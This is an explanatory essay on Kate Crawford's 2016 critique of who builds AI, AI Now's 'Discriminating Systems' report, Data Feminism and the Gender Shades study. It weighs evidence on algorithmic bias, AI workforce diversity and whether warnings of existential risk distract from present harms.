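# Kate Crawford, AI Now and the feminist critique of who builds AI

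## What did Kate Crawford mean by AI's "white guy problem"?

Kate Crawford (born 1974) is an Australian scholar who studies the social and political effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2016 she published an opinion essay in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She argued that machine-learning software already discriminated by race and sex, while prominent people in technology worried about a future machine smarter than any human. She called that worry a distraction and suggested that they held it partly because their own position was comfortable. The essay is an early statement of a feminist critique that the people who build a technology, in this case AI, tend to overlook its harms to others.

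Crawford earned her doctorate at the University of Sydney and worked in media studies in Australia before she joined Microsoft Research. In 2016 she helped organise the Obama White House's workshops on the future of AI. She led one of them with Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, and the two then turned it into a research centre, the AI Now Institute, which opened at New York University on 15 November 2017. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, it was the first AI research institute founded and led by women. Gershgorn (2017) wrote in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* that almost no academic or corporate research existed on the questions the institute was meant to study, such as whether algorithms in criminal justice discriminate against people of colour. Crawford went on to write *Atlas of AI*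 (2021) and is now a research professor at the University of Southern California. She also lists a seat on the Spanish prime minister's AI council.

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a computer system treats or misjudges groups of people. It often begins in the training data, the examples a machine-learning system learns from. A face detector that has seen few dark-skinned faces tends to miss more of them. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. When Crawford wrote, the best-known people warning of it were the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared two years earlier.

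### The argument of the essay

Crawford opened with Elon Musk's and Nick Bostrom's warnings about AI, which she said had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She dismissed this as hand-wringing. She argued that the real problem was sexism and racism already entering the algorithms that sort people into categories and choose which advertisements they see, and that this might be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

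The essay's title comes from a passage that Boing Boing reproduced at the time. In it, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced marginalisation or bias, she argued, the threats had arrived. She concluded that AI reflects the values of its creators, so it matters who designs it, who sits on company boards and which ethical views are considered.

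The phrase "white guy problem" covers two complaints. One is about the people who build AI and fail to notice whom it misjudges, and the other is about the people who decide which dangers of AI deserve money and conferences. They are often the same people, but the complaints need different evidence. Someone could accept that AI systems discriminate and still doubt that the engineers' sex or race has much to do with it. Crawford stated that link in 2016 and gave examples, but she did not test it.

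Her remark about affluent white men may explain why some people find the danger of human extinction vivid, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, and extinction would kill marginalised people too. Crawford hedged the remark with "perhaps", and it works best as a point about attention, since people without much to fear from a biased parole score have more time to worry about other dangers.

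### What her examples show about cause

Crawford's simplest case was Google's photo app, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. She also cited a Nikon camera whose software mistakenly judged Asian people to be blinking and a Hewlett-Packard webcam that had trouble detecting dark-skinned faces. She attributed these errors to the data. Engineers choose the images a system learns from, and a system that learns mostly from white faces will do worse on others.

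That is a plausible account of the Google error, but it does not fit all three cases equally well. Hewlett-Packard said its software looked for contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and could struggle in weak light. If so, the fault lay in a design rule that worked better on some skin tones than others, and a larger collection of photographs alone would not have fixed it. The three cases share a failure of testing, since each company sold a product without finding out how it performed across its customers, or without acting on what it found. These errors alone do not show that a more varied team would have caught them, though it is natural to suppose so.

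The recidivism scores are a harder case. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. It pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. This property, which statisticians call calibration, meant that a judge could read a score of seven the same way for a Black or a white defendant.

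Both sides' calculations were broadly correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that a tool cannot in general satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. To see why, suppose a tool catches 75 per cent of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 75 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

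| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 450 | 225 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 150 | 75 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 75 of 700 (10.7%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet an innocent member of group A is more than three times as likely to get one. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that prove correct and *t* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, the false positive rate is

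*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *v* and *t* are equal across groups but the base rate *p* differs, wrongful flags must also differ unless the tool never errs.

Different staff at Northpointe would not have changed this arithmetic. Social history still affects *p*, because it is measured from arrests and charges, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Somebody also has to decide which error matters more, and a person who fears wrongful detention may choose differently from one who fears a missed offender. The case therefore supports Crawford's point about who governs AI more than her point about who writes the code.

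### The version in *Nature*

In October 2016 Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo restated the argument for scientists in a *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They dropped the remarks about white men but kept the claim that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They wrote that hospitals and courtrooms had adopted such systems without agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on the people subject to them.

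Crawford and Calo sorted the existing responses into compliance, "values in design" and thought experiments, and found all three useful but insufficient. Companies that comply with rules tend to fix problems after an outcry, as Google did with its photo labels. Designers who consult users about their values usually assume the system will go ahead, so they seldom ask whether anyone should build it. Thought experiments about robot takeovers, or about driverless cars choosing whom to hit, leave out more ordinary questions, such as whether the money would do more good in public transport.

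They proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's effects on everyone involved, from conception to regulation, and draw on law, sociology, history and the communities concerned. One of their cases was an algorithm that Chicago police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it did not reduce crime but made those people more likely to be targeted by police. In another case, a hospital model for pneumonia recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records used to train the model to identify who needed further care.

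Prejudice played no part in the asthma case. An all-female team of engineers could have made the same mistake, and a nurse who knew the admission rules might have prevented it. In this version of the argument, harm comes mainly from institutions whose habits shape the data, and the remedy is a wider range of expertise. That is compatible with the essay's demand for a wider range of people, but different from it. Crawford and Calo also granted that AI need not be worse than human decision-makers and might help to reduce human prejudice, which the essay's title obscures. They asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in research of this kind.

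### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They cited Crawford and Calo as one source of the claim. Between February and June 2024, they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that the sets would differ mainly in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of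 causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, concern about immediate harms should have dropped, but in the first study the matching rating for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The only result that favours the distraction claim came from the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce that drop, and its estimate was a rise of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones,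 whichever headlines they had read.

The paper's title is somewhat firmer than its results, which show no consistent distraction. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments found roughly that, but only for readers' concern over a single sitting. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to one applicant cannot give the same money to another. Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers and their funders, whose choices cannot be inferred from a sample of newspaper readers.

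Warning of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns based on such warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern.

Evidence on money and policy is thinner. Crawford said in 2016 that warnings about superintelligence had drawn millions of dollars. This shows that one field grew, but whether it grew at another's expense depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A technology billionaire who gave to research on runaway AI might not otherwise have funded an audit of parole scores. The study of present harms was also growing in those years, as the opening of AI Now shows. A blog post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which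 campaigns on existential risk, even called the "white guy" problem one of the most significant challenges in AI.

Policy agendas offer better evidence for Crawford's side. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the British government had focused its upcoming AI summit on "safety", a word many people associate with superintelligence, and had sidelined democracy, privacy, labour and human rights. A summit has limited sessions, so this is a real example of the two kinds of risk competing for space. But it is only one event, and law-makers have often addressed both kinds together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, covered both civil rights and reports on the most powerful models, and the European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software as well as general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

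Some writers skip the question of displacement and argue directly about priorities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that researchers with shrinking resources should deal with more urgent harms first, partly because AI progress appeared to have slowed. That reason has aged badly, as has the Carnegie Endowment's description of imminent superintelligence as speculative, but a preference for addressing certain harms over uncertain ones does not depend on a slowdown. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues the opposite, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Choosing between these positions depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is and whether work done now would make it less likely, and the identity of the people raising the alarm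 does not settle either question.

Lennard (2026) made a stronger version of the distraction claim in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026. She argued that such warnings conveniently spare executives from answering for known harms, whatever they privately believe. This goes beyond Crawford's point about misdirected attention to describe a political benefit to particular men. As evidence, Lennard noted that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms were spreading. That timing gives executives a motive to change the subject, but the growth of the protests after a decade of talk about extinction suggests they have not succeeded.

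### Who worries about extinction?

Crawford's claim was only about the loudest voices, and it has held up fairly well. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, from December 2025, says the loudest prophets of superintelligence are among the people building it, above all Sam Altman of OpenAI. The executives Lennard criticised, Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk, are rich white men.

Still, a wider range of people now voice concern about AI's existential risks. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Neither speaks for Silicon Valley, and although Burnham largely fits Crawford's demographic picture, *Qiushi* does not.

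Her suggested explanation is harder to check. If privilege makes people fear superintelligence, that fear should be more common among affluent white men than among other people. General surveys tend to show the opposite pattern for concern about AI as a whole. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, women were less likely than men to expect AI to benefit the United States, both in the general public and among AI experts. But that question covers jobs, privacy and everything else as well as extinction. A fair test would measure fear of extinction separately, report the results by race, sex and income, and compare them with the same people's concern about discrimination, since one group can worry more than others about both.

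Crawford has kept to her position. In *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology interview recorded after GPT had made large language models famous, she called the attention to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) "an enormous distraction" from how these systems work and the problems they cause. Her list of problems has since grown. Ahmed (2026), in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, reported her remarks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, at a telecoms congress in Barcelona that March. She raised their use on the battlefield, their access to every unsent message and deleted picture, and a "shell game" in which designer, deployer and customer each disclaim responsibility for what an agent does. She also rejected comparing agents to human intelligence and wanted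 people to ask instead what agents are doing and how to keep track of it.

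## How does AI Now's 2019 report link the AI workforce to discriminatory systems?

Three years after her essay, Crawford returned to the question of who builds AI, this time examining AI companies' workforces with Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, a researcher at AI Now. In *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), they argued that the AI industry's lack of diversity and the bias in its products are "two versions of the same problem", and that fixing either requires work on both.

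The study took a year, and its authors called it a pilot. They reviewed existing research from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, and ran no surveys or experiments. They could therefore present evidence about workplaces alongside evidence about AI systems, but could not measure how much one affects the other.

### The figures and their origins

The statistics come from several places and count different things.

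| Group | Share | Counted among | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18% | Authors at 21 leading AI conferences | Element AI, a research firm, 2019 |
| Women | Under 20% | AI professors | AI Index, 2018 |
| Women | 15% | AI research staff at Facebook | WIRED, from the company's website, 2018 |
| Women | 10% | AI research staff at Google | WIRED, from the company's website, 2018 |
| Black workers | 2.5% | Google's whole workforce | Google's diversity report, 2018 |
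| Black workers | 4% | Facebook's whole workforce | Facebook's diversity report, 2018 |
| Black workers | 4% | Microsoft's whole workforce | Microsoft's diversity page, 2019 |

The figures for women cover people who work on AI, but the racial figures cover whole workforces, including salespeople, lawyers and office managers. The share of Black researchers on an AI team could be lower or higher. The closest thing to a racial count within AI was the recollection of Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of Black in AI, that she was one of six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016.

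The headline findings also give no share for Asian workers, although the report calls the places where AI is made "extremely white", citing Crawford's own 2016 op-ed in a footnote. Google's 2018 diversity report, the source of the 2.5 per cent figure, put Asian employees at about 36 per cent of its US staff and white employees at about 53 per cent. The scarcity of Black workers is real, but Google's figures suggest that "white" is a poor summary of the industry.

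West and colleagues acknowledged that company figures are unreliable. One researcher had found that Google's diversity report covered only 80 per cent of its full-time staff. They also cited Pat Gillette, a former defence lawyer, who said companies can manipulate such reports more easily than the EEO-1. Larger American employers use that form to report the sex and race of their staff to the government, by job category.

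### The feedback loop and Amazon's hiring tool

AI Now claims that discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory AI systems reinforce each other. West and colleagues named this the discrimination feedback loop but never set it out as a sequence. We can do so using their best example, a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) provides the details and draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project.

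1. **Past hiring.** Men held most technical jobs across the industry, and most of the people who sent résumés to Amazon were men.
2. **Training data.** A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms.
3. **Downgraded résumés.** The tool scored candidates from one to five stars. It gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed". It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.
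4. **Future hiring.** If recruiters followed the scores, Amazon would hire fewer women, and the next set of training data would contain fewer of them.

A loop like this could worsen an imbalance as well as preserve it. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people, 250 of them women, apply for 100 jobs. If the selection process were neutral, about 25 of the people hired would be women. If a company used a tool that gave each woman half a man's chance, about 14 would be. If the company then trained its next tool on those hires, the training data would be about 14 per cent women instead of 25 per cent.

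No one has shown that Amazon got that far. Dastin reported that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

The start of the sequence is also uncertain. West and colleagues wrote that the tool compared applicants with previous hires, and they blamed Amazon's past hiring practices. But Dastin wrote that it learned from résumés submitted to the company. If most applicants were men, the training data would have been mostly male even if Amazon had treated every applicant fairly. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued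 that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training set is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce. This argument applies whatever made the workforce male.

Any team, whatever its makeup, would have got much the same penalties by applying the same method to the same résumés. The developers did choose the method, and a more varied team might have questioned using past résumés as a guide to future talent. But it might also have made the same choice, since machine learning ordinarily works by learning from past examples. Developers also decide whether to check a tool for bias, and Amazon's did this fairly well. Its own specialists noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, though they could not rule out the models using other signs of an applicant's sex. Dastin did not report the specialists' sex or race, so the case cannot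 show that a lack of diversity caused the bias or delayed its discovery.

Most of the other systems that West and colleagues discussed fit a feedback loop less well, because a loop requires an AI system to affect recruitment, promotion or working conditions. Only 7 per cent of the images in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a popular collection of more than 15,000 photographs for training face recognition, showed Black people. West and colleagues traced this to the news media of the early 2000s, which mostly showed white men in positions of power. They also cited a health-care algorithm that enrolled white patients in a support programme more often than equally ill Black patients. Both are serious failures, but neither changes who gets a job at an AI company.

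A firm's culture can also influence its products through its response to criticism. When two women of colour found that Amazon's face-analysis service made its worst errors on dark-skinned women, Amazon tried to discredit their research. West and colleagues read this as the same prejudice the research had exposed. A company may attack an embarrassing study whoever wrote it, so Amazon's reaction alone does not establish prejudice, but West and colleagues' account of workplaces makes the suspicion reasonable. Women at Microsoft said that managers had passed them over for promotion and that the personnel department had dismissed their complaints. People who have learned that complaints are dismissed are less likely to raise one about a product.

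### Is there a shortage of candidates?

Technology companies often blamed their lack of diversity on the pipeline, arguing that too few diverse candidates are trained. Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote in 2016 that better representation would depend on more people gaining the necessary skills in public schools. West and colleagues responded by citing a study by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which found that 91 large technology companies in Silicon Valley had hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook that year. Facebook recruited in much the same labour market, so a general shortage of candidates could not explain why it lagged behind them.

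They also pointed out that almost half of the women who enter technology eventually leave, more than double the rate for men. A study of recruitment sessions at a West Coast university found that companies sent mostly male presenters, and that the female engineers who attended seldom spoke, or spoke only about company culture. Carnegie Mellon University quite easily achieved a sharp rise in the number of women enrolling in computer science by looking for leadership experience instead of requiring previous programming experience. Grades and test scores did not fall.

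But the report's own figures give the pipeline explanation some support. Women made up 18 per cent of American computer science majors in 2015, the same as their share of authors at leading AI conferences. The two groups differ, since the conferences are international and many authors have doctorates, but a field that draws on such graduates would struggle to reach parity quickly even if hiring were perfectly fair. Google's 10 per cent was well below that level, which suggests that the supply of graduates was not the only cause there. The report's strongest argument is that universities and employers help to create the shortage they complain of. It is less convincing when it treats decades of studies without progress as evidence against the pipeline explanation, since the shortage may have persisted because schools and universities changed so little.

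The report's criticism of funding is easier to accept. Thirty-two leading technology companies gave about $500 million to philanthropy in 2017, but only $335,000 of that went to programmes for women and girls of colour.

### The recommendations

*Discriminating Systems* ends its findings with twelve recommendations, eight about workplaces and four about AI systems. Under the workplace recommendations, companies should publish pay by race and sex and close the gaps, including for contract workers. They should also report harassment and discrimination claims, explain how they hire and promote, and recruit beyond elite universities. They should put more people from underrepresented groups in senior posts and tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping people from these groups. Universities and conference committees should diversify too.

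The four recommendations about systems would be worth following no matter who worked at the companies. West and colleagues asked for public information about where AI systems are used and why. They wanted trials before release, independent audits and continued monitoring in sensitive fields. They also wanted research on bias to draw on more disciplines and study how people use a system, and they recommended considering whether a system should exist at all.

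That final demand reflects their view that some systems do harm even when they work as intended, such as software that claims to detect sexual orientation or criminality from a photograph. Training it on more varied faces would only make a bad idea look respectable. Better face recognition can also hurt the people it used to miss, if police use it mainly to watch them. When Uber's face check locked out transgender drivers, West and colleagues suggested that another way of verifying accounts might be better than collecting more pictures of people in transition.

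This part of the report's argument is hard to reconcile with its claim that workforce diversity and bias are one problem, since a diverse team could build an accurate surveillance system that a homogeneous team might refuse to build. The report evidently acknowledges the difficulty, because it says the objective should not be simply to "diversify the privileged class of technical workers" in the hope that equity would follow. It presents organised workers as a more promising source of change. Some 20,000 Google employees had walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Google then ended forced arbitration of such complaints for full-time staff. Whittaker was one of the walkout's organisers, so she was describing a movement she had helped to lead.

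### Cognitive diversity and the Damore memo

Some people in the industry agreed that diversity mattered but disagreed about what it meant. Advocates of "cognitive diversity" wanted variety in how people think, either alongside diversity of race and sex or instead of it. Regina Dugan, then a vice president of engineering at Facebook, called cognitive diversity the ultimate goal in 2017 but insisted that it went together with diversity of identity. By contrast, a commenter on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology workers, argued that saying women add variety assumes that they differ from men, which is itself a stereotype.

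If women notice no more than men do, their absence cannot explain what AI companies missed, which is a problem for anyone who thinks hiring more women will change what those companies build. The best answer is that people learn from how others treat them, so a difference in what they notice need not be innate. West and colleagues replied slightly differently, arguing that calls for cognitive diversity treat all differences as equal and leave out the history of exclusion, so a company could call a room of white men diverse because they disagree with one another.

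James Damore, a software engineer at Google, made the best-known case against the company's diversity policies in an internal memo in July 2017. He wrote that the distribution of preferences and abilities differs between men and women "in part due to biological causes", and that this might explain some of the gap in technology jobs and leadership. If so, unequal numbers would not by themselves prove discrimination, and policies aimed at equal representation could be unfair to individuals. Damore said that he valued diversity, did not deny that sexism exists and did not endorse stereotypes. Google fired him, and his complaint to the federal labour board failed.

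West and colleagues called Damore's memo biological determinism, the belief that social inequality reflects inborn differences. They placed it in a long history of such arguments and compared it with AI systems that are supposed to read character from a face. The label overstates his position, because Damore wrote about averages and said biology was only part of the cause. The bad history of such arguments doesn't refute a claim about preferences either. Their report contains stronger evidence against his argument. Women's share of American computer science majors fell from 37 per cent in 1984 to 18 per cent in 2015, and one study found that women made up half of computer science students in Malaysia. Biology cannot have changed that much in three decades, nor does it plausibly differ that much between countries. Some average difference in preferences could still exist, but social conditions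 clearly have a large effect on how many women study computer science.

The dispute became more awkward in 2019, when Google appointed Kay Coles James to an advisory council on AI. James was a Black woman who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, so her appointment made the panel more diverse in race, sex and opinion. Google workers, with Whittaker again among the organisers, objected to her positions on gay and transgender rights and on immigration. West and colleagues used the case to show the limits of cognitive diversity. It also shows that they did not think identity was enough, and that a person's views mattered to them at least as much.

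### The workforce since 2019

In 2019 AI Now distrusted a World Economic Forum estimate that 22 per cent of AI workers were women, because it was based on the skills LinkedIn users listed and on guesses of their sex from their first names. Most of the recent figures also come from LinkedIn, which has a long-running data partnership with the Forum, according to the Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025). These figures count AI jobs broadly, so they are not an update of the 10 and 15 per cent for research staff.

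By that broader measure, women hold 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026), which used data on about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women hold a smaller share of senior roles. The Persistent reported that they hold 13 per cent of executive AI roles in companies where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly AI-related, and Fortune (2026) reported that they make up 20 per cent of heads of AI across employers.

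New hiring in the United States has not closed the gap. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), women were 26 per cent of people hired into AI roles in 2025, compared with half of those hired elsewhere. Men took 82 per cent of new jobs as "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI labs, with a median listed salary of $223,000. Women got about half of the data annotator jobs, which involve labelling the examples that AI systems learn from and had a median listed salary of $51,000. Many women therefore help to make AI, but most have little say over what is built.

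Researchers' nationalities also complicate the picture of a white industry. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Among those working at American institutions, about 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality and an even weaker one to ethnicity, but these figures do not fit the description of the workforce as "extremely white".

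Black and Latino representation at Google has grown since AI Now's report. TechRepublic's *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals* gives the company's most recent US figures at the time as 5.7 per cent Black and 7.5 per cent Latino, compared with 2.5 and 3.6 per cent in Google's 2018 report. Google changed how it counts people of more than one race between the two sets of figures, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with AI Now's view that company diversity programmes achieve next to nothing.

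Those programmes have since lost much of their support. President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 that pressed government contractors to drop diversity schemes, and Google abandoned its hiring goals within weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. Amazon and Meta also cut back. By November 2025 Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose racial figures AI Now had used, had all stopped publishing workforce diversity data, according to WIRED. Abi Adamson, a diversity consultant, told HR Brew (2025) that such reports had been "accountability mechanisms".

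*US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reported that 24 of the hundred largest listed American companies stopped releasing their EEO-1 forms in 2025, while 60 still released them. On 21 July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which has collected the form since 1966, voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the form costs employers hundreds of millions of dollars and may encourage them to discriminate to improve their numbers. Former Democratic commissioners called that speculation and said the data help the agency find patterns of discrimination. Most of the 22 speakers at a public hearing in August opposed the change and six supported it, according to *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection* (Savage and Olson, 2026). The law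 firm Littler noted that the commission had not opened its filing portal in May as expected, leaving it unclear whether employers would have to report their 2025 figures.

The commission has also removed from its website a 2024 report on the technology sector that found almost no gains for women between 2014 and 2022. Ending the EEO-1 would remove the source that AI Now considered harder to manipulate than companies' own reports. However, the form could not show the racial makeup of AI teams, because its ten broad job categories don't separate AI researchers from other staff.

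## How do Data Feminism and Atlas of AI explain overlooked harms?

In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT and Lauren Klein of Emory University proposed that a team's makeup leads it to overlook a harm because people whom society treats well have trouble seeing how it treats others. Even a complete count of AI researchers by race and sex would not show this cause. Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) focuses less on engineers than on the companies and governments they work for.

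*Data Feminism* has seven principles: examine power, challenge power, make labour visible, consider context, embrace pluralism, rethink binaries and hierarchies, and elevate emotion and embodiment. The argument about who builds AI appears mainly under the first principle, in *The Power Chapter*.

### The privilege hazard

D'Ignazio and Klein took their account of power from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose "matrix of domination" has four domains. The structural domain is laws and institutions, the disciplinary domain is the bureaucracy that applies them, the hegemonic domain is culture and media, and the interpersonal domain is everyday experience. D'Ignazio and Klein illustrated all four with American voting. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment tied the vote to "male citizens" (structural). Long after women had won the vote, literacy tests and purges of voter rolls kept many poor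 people and people of colour from voting (disciplinary). A pamphlet from the 1910s told women they did not need a ballot to clean a sink spout (hegemonic), and a worker who loses half a day's pay queuing to vote feels the result (interpersonal).

Collins's model belongs to the tradition of intersectionality, which holds that race, gender, class and other positions combine, so their effects cannot be studied one at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in 1989. One case she analyzed was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company had employed women for years, but only white women, and the court refused to let the plaintiffs combine a claim of sex discrimination with one of race discrimination.

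D'Ignazio and Klein asked three questions about data science: who does it, who benefits or suffers from it, and whose goals it serves. To answer the first, they drew on AI Now's workforce figures. They argued that small teams from dominant groups build systems for the whole world and suffer from a "privilege hazard", privileged people's difficulty in recognising oppression. They imagined a straight white man with technical credentials who applies for a credit card, finds companies eager for his business, and has no reason to wonder whom a credit-scoring program might reject.

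In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein cited Crawford for the idea that the biggest threat from AI is that it will build discrimination into society's digital infrastructure, not that it will outsmart humans. Crawford had suggested in 2016 that privilege might affect which dangers people fear, and D'Ignazio and Klein made the broader claim that privilege limits which dangers people can see.

### Buolamwini's mask and Gender Shades

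Their main example is Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American computer scientist. As a graduate student at MIT, she worked on a class project with software that could not detect her face, although it detected those of her lighter-skinned collaborators. It also detected a face she had drawn on her hand and, when she put on a white mask, the mask.

Buolamwini then tested commercial products with Timnit Gebru, who was at Microsoft Research. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest grades as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, that labels faces as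 male or female. These are the shares that each program mislabelled:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's program mislabelled about 94 of 270 darker-skinned women and one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Picture quality does not fully explain the gap, because darker-skinned women also had the highest error rate among the South African politicians, whose photographs were of consistent quality.

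The table also shows why intersectionality matters. IBM's error rate was 11.7 percentage points higher for darker-skinned men, and 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women, than for lighter-skinned men. If these two disadvantages simply added up, the program would have mislabelled about 19 per cent of darker-skinned women, but it mislabelled almost 35 per cent. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so anyone who tested it only on men would have concluded that skin colour made no difference.

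A company could easily miss such errors if it looked only at averages. In IJB-A, a set of test photographs released by the US government, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. If IBM had used a test set with that mix and its program had made errors at the rates above, its overall error rate would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12. Developers can miss the errors without being prejudiced, simply by not breaking down the results by group, and people who always do well in such tests may well be less likely to ask for that breakdown.

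But D'Ignazio and Klein overstated how little others had noticed. They wrote that no coder, tester or user of the software had identified such a problem "or even thought to look". Yet Buolamwini and Gebru cited a 2012 study that found face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. They also cited a 2015 government evaluation of nine gender classifiers that found lower accuracy on women's faces. Buolamwini and Gebru went further by breaking down the results of such software by skin type and sex together.

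An argument about elite white men in Silicon Valley can hardly explain the errors of Face++, a company headquartered in China. A mostly male staff or training data with few dark-skinned women might explain them, but none of the three companies said what data it had used. Earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to work better on their own populations. The hazard may therefore come from belonging to whichever group is the local majority.

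The companies improved their products quickly. In a 2019 follow-up study, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Their workforces probably changed little in that time, so the existing engineers could evidently fix the problem once someone had measured it and published the results.

### Missing datasets

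Buolamwini and Gebru could expose these errors because they could test the software themselves. Other harms go unnoticed because nobody collects data on them. The artist Mimi Onuoha's *Library of Missing Datasets* is a filing cabinet of empty, labelled folders, including one for people excluded from public housing because of criminal records.

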